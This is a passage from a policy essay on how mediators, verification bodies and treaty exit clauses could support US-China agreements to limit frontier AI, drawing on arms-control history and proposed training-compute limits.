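Singapore has also done some drafting. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers and officials, including Americans and Chinese, who produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They looked for topics on which even competitors gain by sharing results. The document covers research on measuring the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones and keeping control of them once they're in use. It sets no limits on AI, but officials could use it to choose what to discuss first. Singapore trades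 heavily with both countries and would suffer from a rupture between them. Under Kydd's theory, Singapore resembles the mediator who wants peace above all, so its drafts would probably be more useful than its warnings.

Outsiders can also compare the two sides' documents for negotiators. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies, line by line and in the original languages. It finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on how much users should know about an AI system. A drafter could start with those shared passages. But the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important, President Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force.

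Coalitions of middle powers have also drafted texts. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on military AI, and the seven states that proposed a protocol in Geneva offered a detailed timetable. These coalitions have struggled to get the United States and China to accept their texts.

Some middle powers also have leverage over the supply of AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If these countries acted together, they could make AI development slower and more expensive for both the United States and China. So far their position has mostly helped the United States. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would risk a quarrel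 with the United States, which protects them, if they used the same leverage against it.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel on AI comes closest to the 1958 conference of experts. Its members serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Each year they are to publish a summary of the evidence that informs policymakers without telling them what to do. The General Assembly scheduled the Global Dialogue for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Its two chairs write the closing summary, so delegates don't have to negotiate a text and no state can block one.

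The panel is least likely to persuade the United States, the government that most needs persuading. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, and the United States voted against. American officials reject the idea of global governance of AI, and would probably treat an alarming report from a UN body as an argument for such governance.

The panel also depends largely on published research, which Fey and Ramsay don't count as independent knowledge because both sides already have it. A panel without access to AI companies' unpublished results couldn't tell the United States or China how close the other was to a breakthrough. But many disagreements about AI are between experts who have read the same papers, and a panel that includes Americans and Chinese could explain what evidence would settle them. Climate scientists have done this for governments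 since 1990, although governments that accepted the science still disagreed about who should cut emissions.

### Who could check an agreement?

Seismic waves cross borders, so a Swedish scientist could detect a Soviet nuclear test without anyone's permission. Training an AI model produces no such signal. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not what its computers are doing.

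Outsiders can test models after release. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, and American companies sell access to theirs. A British or Singaporean institute could run the same tests on both and tell each government what it found. The tests would give the institute some of the independent knowledge that Fey and Ramsay require of a third party. It would learn much less about unreleased models, which matter most in a race, unless the companies gave it access to them.

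A verification body can also start preparing before governments are ready to use it. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, a group of scientific experts in Geneva began working out how countries could exchange seismic data, and it later ran large trials. When governments negotiated a complete test ban in the mid-1990s, they could build on two decades of its work. The treaty has never entered into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but its monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. A similar group for AI could test ways of monitoring data centres now, without asking any government to accept a limit.

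### Mediators without leverage

A sceptic would reply that none of this matters if the United States and China don't want to listen. They are stronger than any mediator and can leave whenever they like. *Navigating Multipolarity* (van der Horst and Niu) describes how China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. No outsider had the means to bring it back. During the Cold War, the superpowers also preferred to negotiate directly once they were serious, and mostly wanted other countries to provide a venue.

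A third party without leverage can still provide information and draft proposals, though it can't offer rewards or impose penalties. In October 1962 the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, could neither pay nor threaten Kennedy or Khrushchev. He asked the Soviet Union to stop sending arms to Cuba while talks took place, and Khrushchev agreed. It was easier for Khrushchev to accept a request from the UN than a demand from Washington. The two superpowers still had to settle the crisis themselves, and both were frightened enough to want a settlement.

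This kind of help works only in certain stalemates. A good draft can rescue talks when a zone of agreement exists but nobody has found it. Good information can create a zone of agreement when mutual optimism, with each side overrating its chances, has prevented one. Neither is much use if a government has a realistic view of its chances and still prefers to race. A mediator also cannot make the moment ripe, in Zartman's sense, without some pain to point to.

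Van der Horst and Niu suggest starting with two or more mediators, such as retired diplomats with close ties to leaders, who would consult Washington, Beijing and Moscow separately. The proposal mainly concerns nuclear weapons, but it suits AI fairly well. If one mediator was close to Washington and another to Beijing, each could deliver the warnings that Kydd thinks only a friend can. The mediators could begin with a narrow question, such as which AI incidents each government would want to hear about.

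Such consultations could also take years and produce nothing. An American and Chinese dialogue on nuclear weapons, which officials attended unofficially, met regularly in Beijing and Hawaii for 15 years but ended in 2019 without leading to sustained official talks. Van der Horst and Niu therefore want officials to give unofficial groups specific problems to work on. They also discuss alternatives to small steps, such as tackling the hardest issue first or negotiating several linked issues in parallel. For AI, one group could discuss chips while another discussed testing, with neither result final until both were. That would give China a reason to stay, but a quarrel over chips could then hold up an agreement on testing that both sides already wanted.

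Van der Horst and Niu accept that the great powers may not admit a third party until a crisis frightens them. U Thant had been in office for almost a year when the Cuban missile crisis began, and he could write to both leaders on the same day. An AI crisis could move faster, so the two governments would need to know beforehand whom they were willing to hear from.

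## Exit options agreed in advance

Governments can also agree in advance on how each may withdraw from a commitment. A president who doubts that an AI treaty will work might still sign it if he can withdraw later, but then the other side will want the same option.

Most treaties offer some way out. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of agreements on economics, security, human rights and the environment. About 70% had a withdrawal clause and 19% had a clause for escaping an obligation. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had neither clause and no end date. *(Re)discovering the continent*, an earlier chapter of the same book, reports that more than 80% of the economic agreements had an end date.

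### Ways out of treaties and talks

| Device | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal with notice | A state leaves for any reason after a set delay | The Paris climate agreement, with one year's notice |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | A state has to explain what endangered its "supreme interests" | The Biological Weapons Convention, with three months' notice |
| Fixed expiry | The treaty ends on a set date unless its members extend it | New START, on long-range nuclear weapons |
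| Temporary escape | A state suspends one obligation but remains a member | World trade rules on sudden surges of imports |
| Staged relaxation | A restriction loosens once a stated condition holds | The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which lifted sanctions after inspectors confirmed Iran's cuts |

Withdrawal clauses and end dates differ in what happens if nobody acts. A treaty with a withdrawal clause continues until a member leaves, while a treaty with an end date lapses unless its members agree to keep it. This difference matters in a comfortable stalemate, when governments have little reason to act.

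A treaty can also make members wait before giving notice of withdrawal. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but no member could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years. The United States therefore did not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost, and it rejoined 107 days later.

Governments can limit their risk before there is a treaty to withdraw from. Lawyers mark settlement letters "without prejudice", which generally keeps an offer out of court if the talks fail. Diplomats do something similar when they agree that taking part in talks won't count as accepting a legal position. The Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons leaves open the legal nature of the instrument under discussion. American and Chinese officials could exchange AI testing methods on the same basis, so that China could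 take part without accepting an American definition of a dangerous model.

Talks can have a time limit as well. In November 2013 Iran and six other countries agreed on a six-month deal in which Iran froze parts of its nuclear programme in return for limited sanctions relief. They extended it several times while negotiating the full agreement of July 2015. The short term made the freeze easier to accept, because either side could let it lapse. But a deadline puts little pressure on governments that lose nothing by extending it.

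### What a right to leave is worth

Suppose a state values having no agreement at 45. It values a treaty at 60 if the treaty works, which has a probability of 0.8, and at −40 if it goes wrong, perhaps because the partner cheats. The treaty's expected value is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40, so the state refuses to join.

With a right to leave, the state can get out if the treaty goes wrong, before the damage grows, and end up with 20 instead of −40. The treaty is then worth 52 on average, so the state joins.

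The partner will want the same right. Each side then has to prepare for the other's departure, for example by keeping research teams and data centres ready for a race. If these preparations reduce the value of a working treaty from 60 to 50, the average falls to 44 and the state refuses again. It would join only if a working treaty were worth at least 51.25, so the partner's right to leave can lower that value by no more than 8.75.

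A notice period reduces that disadvantage because the partner can't leave overnight. But it also slows the state's own exit when the treaty goes wrong. The table adds two invented cases to show how these effects might balance.

| Who may leave | Value if the treaty works | Value if it goes wrong | Average | Does the state join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | −40 | 40 | No |
| This state only | 60 | 20 | 52 | Yes |
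| Both, immediately | 50 | 20 | 44 | No |
| Both, with six months' notice | 57 | 5 | 46.6 | Yes |
| Both, with two years' notice | 59 | −25 | 42.2 | No |

Stated conditions for exit also reduce the loss caused by the partner's right to leave. If members may leave only when something has gone wrong, the partner has no right to abandon a treaty that works, and a working treaty should again be worth nearly 60. However, this depends on who decides whether something has gone wrong, because a partner that judges its own case can always find a reason to leave.

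Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes the same trade-off. Easy exit encourages more states to join and can make them willing to promise more, but it gives them less reason to put effort into a treaty that others may abandon. If exit is too hard, states may stay out, or break the treaty when complying becomes too burdensome.

A right to leave is valuable only to a state that is unsure how the treaty will turn out. If the state in the example expected 61 without a treaty, an exit clause would give it no reason to join, because even a working treaty is worth only 60. Trump may be in that position because he is confident of winning the AI race.

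### Paying to escape

Leaving a treaty is a drastic response to a temporary problem. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modelled clauses that let a government suspend a trade concession temporarily and then return to the agreement. In their model, two governments first bargain over the penalty for using the clause. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each can keep the agreement, break it, or use the clause and accept the penalty. Neither knows how strongly its own industries will demand protection in future.

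Suppose that raising a tariff is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year, 6 in a bad year and 20 in a terrible one, and that keeping the agreement is worth 10. If the penalty for raising the tariff is 4, the government complies in ordinary years, and in the others it raises the tariff and pays the penalty. If the penalty is 1, it does this every year, so the agreement achieves very little. If the penalty is 12, it complies in ordinary and bad years, but in a terrible year it breaks the agreement for good, because the penalty is more than the agreement is worth.

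No outside authority has to collect the penalty. A government that pays it openly keeps its reputation, and its partners tolerate its use of the escape clause because they may want to use it themselves. The institution only has to tell the members whether the government paid.

Rosendorff and Milner think an escape clause can also make the first agreement easier to reach. Fearon argued that states hold out longer for good terms when a deal is likely to last. If they can adjust the terms later, they have less reason to hold out at the start.

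They report that American industries and officials brought 92 cases under the main US escape law between 1975 and 1990, and that 13 industries received protection. Countries worldwide had invoked antidumping rules, which are usually cheaper to use, more than 2,000 times since 1970. This evidence fits the model but doesn't really test it, because it compares US cases with worldwide ones.

A temporary escape is harder to design for a limit on AI training than for a limit on tariffs. A government that raises a tariff in a bad year can lower it again later, but a government that exceeds a training limit still has the model. It could delete the model, but its partner would have trouble checking that no copy remained. Temporary escape is better suited to duties such as inspection. For example, a government could refuse one visit to a sensitive data centre and accept two elsewhere in return.

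### Notice periods, and how often states leave

Koremenos and Nau (2010) argued in *Exit, No Exit* that a fairly long notice period protects members from a partner's sudden, opportunistic departure. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) combines this argument with the idea that a right to leave is a kind of insurance. Both the notice period and the right to leave should encourage states to join.

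Governments seem to choose these terms with some care. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) cites Koremenos's finding that notice periods tend to be longer when members are tempted to cheat. Waiting periods, which must pass before a member may give notice, tend to be longer when governments worry about keeping their own promises. A limit on AI would probably raise both problems, since each side would be tempted to cheat and a new president might want to drop the policy.

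Treaty exits are uncommon but not extraordinary. In a 2005 article, Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 and 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. The exits were concentrated in a few treaties, since states had left only 191 of the 5,416 concluded since 1945. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14% of those concluded in the first five years after the war.

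Some of these exits were routine, with a government dropping an obsolete treaty or replacing it with a newer one. The low overall exit rate is therefore encouraging for treaties in general, but it's weak evidence about an AI treaty that a member might leave to win a race.

Helfer's count also leaves out threats to withdraw. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which limited how much airlines had to pay injured passengers. The notice period gave both sides time to bargain, and the United States cancelled the notice the following year, after airlines had agreed to a higher limit.

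Unhappy members may leave even when a treaty has no exit clause. The UN Charter has none, but Indonesia left the UN in 1965 and returned the next year.

### Four exits from arms control

Arms control treaties often require a withdrawing state to explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but Helfer notes that they usually let that state decide for itself whether such events have occurred.

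The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, had a clause of this kind and no end date. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice. He said the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue states". Russia called the decision a mistake but could not overrule it. The day after the American exit took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences.

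In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States opened talks, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal then froze its main nuclear site for about eight years. In January 2003, North Korea revived the old notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Many treaty members have never accepted that it left lawfully. It tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

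In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 INF Treaty on medium-range missiles, which Russia denied. The first Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. The United States tested a missile of a formerly banned type on 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended. Its engineers had been able to start work earlier because the treaty allowed research.

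New START ended without either government giving notice of withdrawal. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and ran for ten years from February 2011, with a possible extension of up to five. The two governments agreed to the full extension two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, although it said it would stay within the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreed replacement.

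| Treaty | Way out | What the notice or deadline achieved |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | An orderly exit, but no change of mind |
| NPT | Extraordinary events, three months' notice | Talks in 1993, but almost no warning in 2003 |
| INF Treaty | Extraordinary events, six months' notice | Time to prepare a missile test |
| New START | Fixed term with one extension | A five-year extension in 2021, then nothing |

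In both American withdrawals, the government cited threats from countries outside the treaty. A treaty between the United States and China would face the same problem if a third country became able to build frontier AI. But these cases all ended badly, so they make exit clauses seem more commonly used than they are. Only North Korea has invoked the NPT's exit clause, and no state has invoked the one in the Biological Weapons Convention.

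### How a limit on AI might end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes an agreement that limits how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. China and the members of NATO have signed it, but a few weaker AI powers have not. Members can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke looked at eight sets of treaties, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that spelled out when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty could end. Their exit terms mostly cover members who want to leave before then. A limit on AI needs conditions for ending it because its supporters generally want to lift it once development is safe.

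Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria and ranks them in this order:

1. accuracy, meaning whether the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies try to game it
2. preservation of sovereignty, meaning whether a government can still change its mind
3. verifiability, meaning whether everyone can tell that the condition holds
4. precedent in earlier treaties.

The ranking depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A less fearful government would put more weight on sovereignty and verifiability.

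| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
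| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness covers research on AI safety and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It scores best on accuracy, but nobody has a good way to measure it. In an experiment Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relaxed the limit after the first result would soon have regretted it.

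Counting incidents is easier, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit in place could cause one deliberately. A period without incidents under the limit also wouldn't prove that more powerful models were safe.

Finke therefore recommends starting with the limit and settling the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The members would have to agree to these conditions. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The 1985 ozone convention also left details for later, but it postponed the restrictions themselves, and Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that.

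The expiry date would make this agreement easier to sign, but, as with New START, a member that wanted to return to the race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limit to lapse. Finke suggests that some members could have the power to decide for the rest. The United States and China would presumably both insist on belonging to that group, so either could still refuse.

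Members could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives this figure from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest plan for a gigawatt site, one of the largest now being built, is 12 months, but the fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four. A member that wants to stay ahead must be free to act before the outsider finishes. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so it is fairly short but not unusual.

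This calculation gives a departing member enough time to respond to an outsider, but it doesn't account for how much warning the remaining members need. If the United States left because of a project in a third country, China would also have four months to prepare for an unrestricted American programme. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

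### A limit without an end date

Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter agreement. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The halt would last until the world could develop superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades.

Finke cites three of their conditions for ending it. Experts would have to agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence (making it pursue the aims its developers intend) work. There would also have to be strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

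| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Until development is safe, possibly decades |
| Who can change the limit | The members, on a new organisation's proposal | A council that starts with the United States and China |
| If members disagree about safety | The limit expires | The limit stays |
| Countries outside | A reason to let members leave | Targets for persuasion, sanctions and, if needed, disruption |

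A government that fears being trapped in a bad agreement would prefer Finke's terms, while one that fears its partner will leave would prefer those of Scher and his co-authors. The coalition in Scher's paper would put pressure on countries outside it, so a member that left might expect the same treatment. This would discourage opportunistic exits but also make a cautious government think harder before joining.

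Scher and his co-authors would let the council change the training thresholds after the agreement took effect, and they describe how governments could build up to the full agreement in stages. Small stages are easier to accept during a comfortable stalemate, since a government can stop before the next one. However, Washington and Beijing would both have to want to continue at every stage.

### When AI moves faster than the notice period

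One objection is that no notice period can be long enough for AI. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A Chinese government that prepared in secret, gave four months' notice and then trained at full scale might overtake the United States before it had restarted its programme. A longer notice period, such as two years, might not help, because a state that expected to win would be tempted to break the agreement instead of waiting.

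On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing after an informal pause of almost three years. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out dozens of tests that autumn. Its scientists had obviously prepared while the pause was in force. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

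When a state leaves a treaty, its partner's warning time depends on both the notice period and how long the leaving state would then need to build a dangerous model. A treaty can lengthen that second period. The 2015 Iran deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. Under the agreement that Scher and his co-authors propose, chips would sit in monitored facilities and large training runs would have stopped. If a leaving state then needed nine months to train a dangerous model, a four-month notice period would give its partner 13 months' warning.

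A treaty could also release the other members as soon as one gives notice. The leaving state would remain bound for four months while its rivals were free to start, so it would gain nothing by being the first to leave. But a notice given only as a bargaining threat, as in the airline case, could start the race.

These replies are convincing for projects that need new data centres or thousands of chips in known locations, but much less so if a better algorithm lets a state train a dangerous model with the computing power it already has. Finke accepts that construction times may fall, and Scher and his co-authors warn that new development methods could weaken their agreement. Members could review the notice period every year, but the review would be too late if the breakthrough came between meetings.

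A state that cheats in secret gives no notice, so the members also need a way to detect violations. Removing the exit clause wouldn't solve this problem, because a determined government could still leave and would then have no procedure to follow.

The speed of AI development is less of an obstacle to a useful exit clause for the US-China incident channel. Beijing has previously broken off military talks because of disputes over Taiwan, and could do the same with this channel. The two governments could promise to give 30 days' notice before suspending it and to keep answering calls until then. This would keep them in contact during the first month of a dispute without restricting either country's AI companies.
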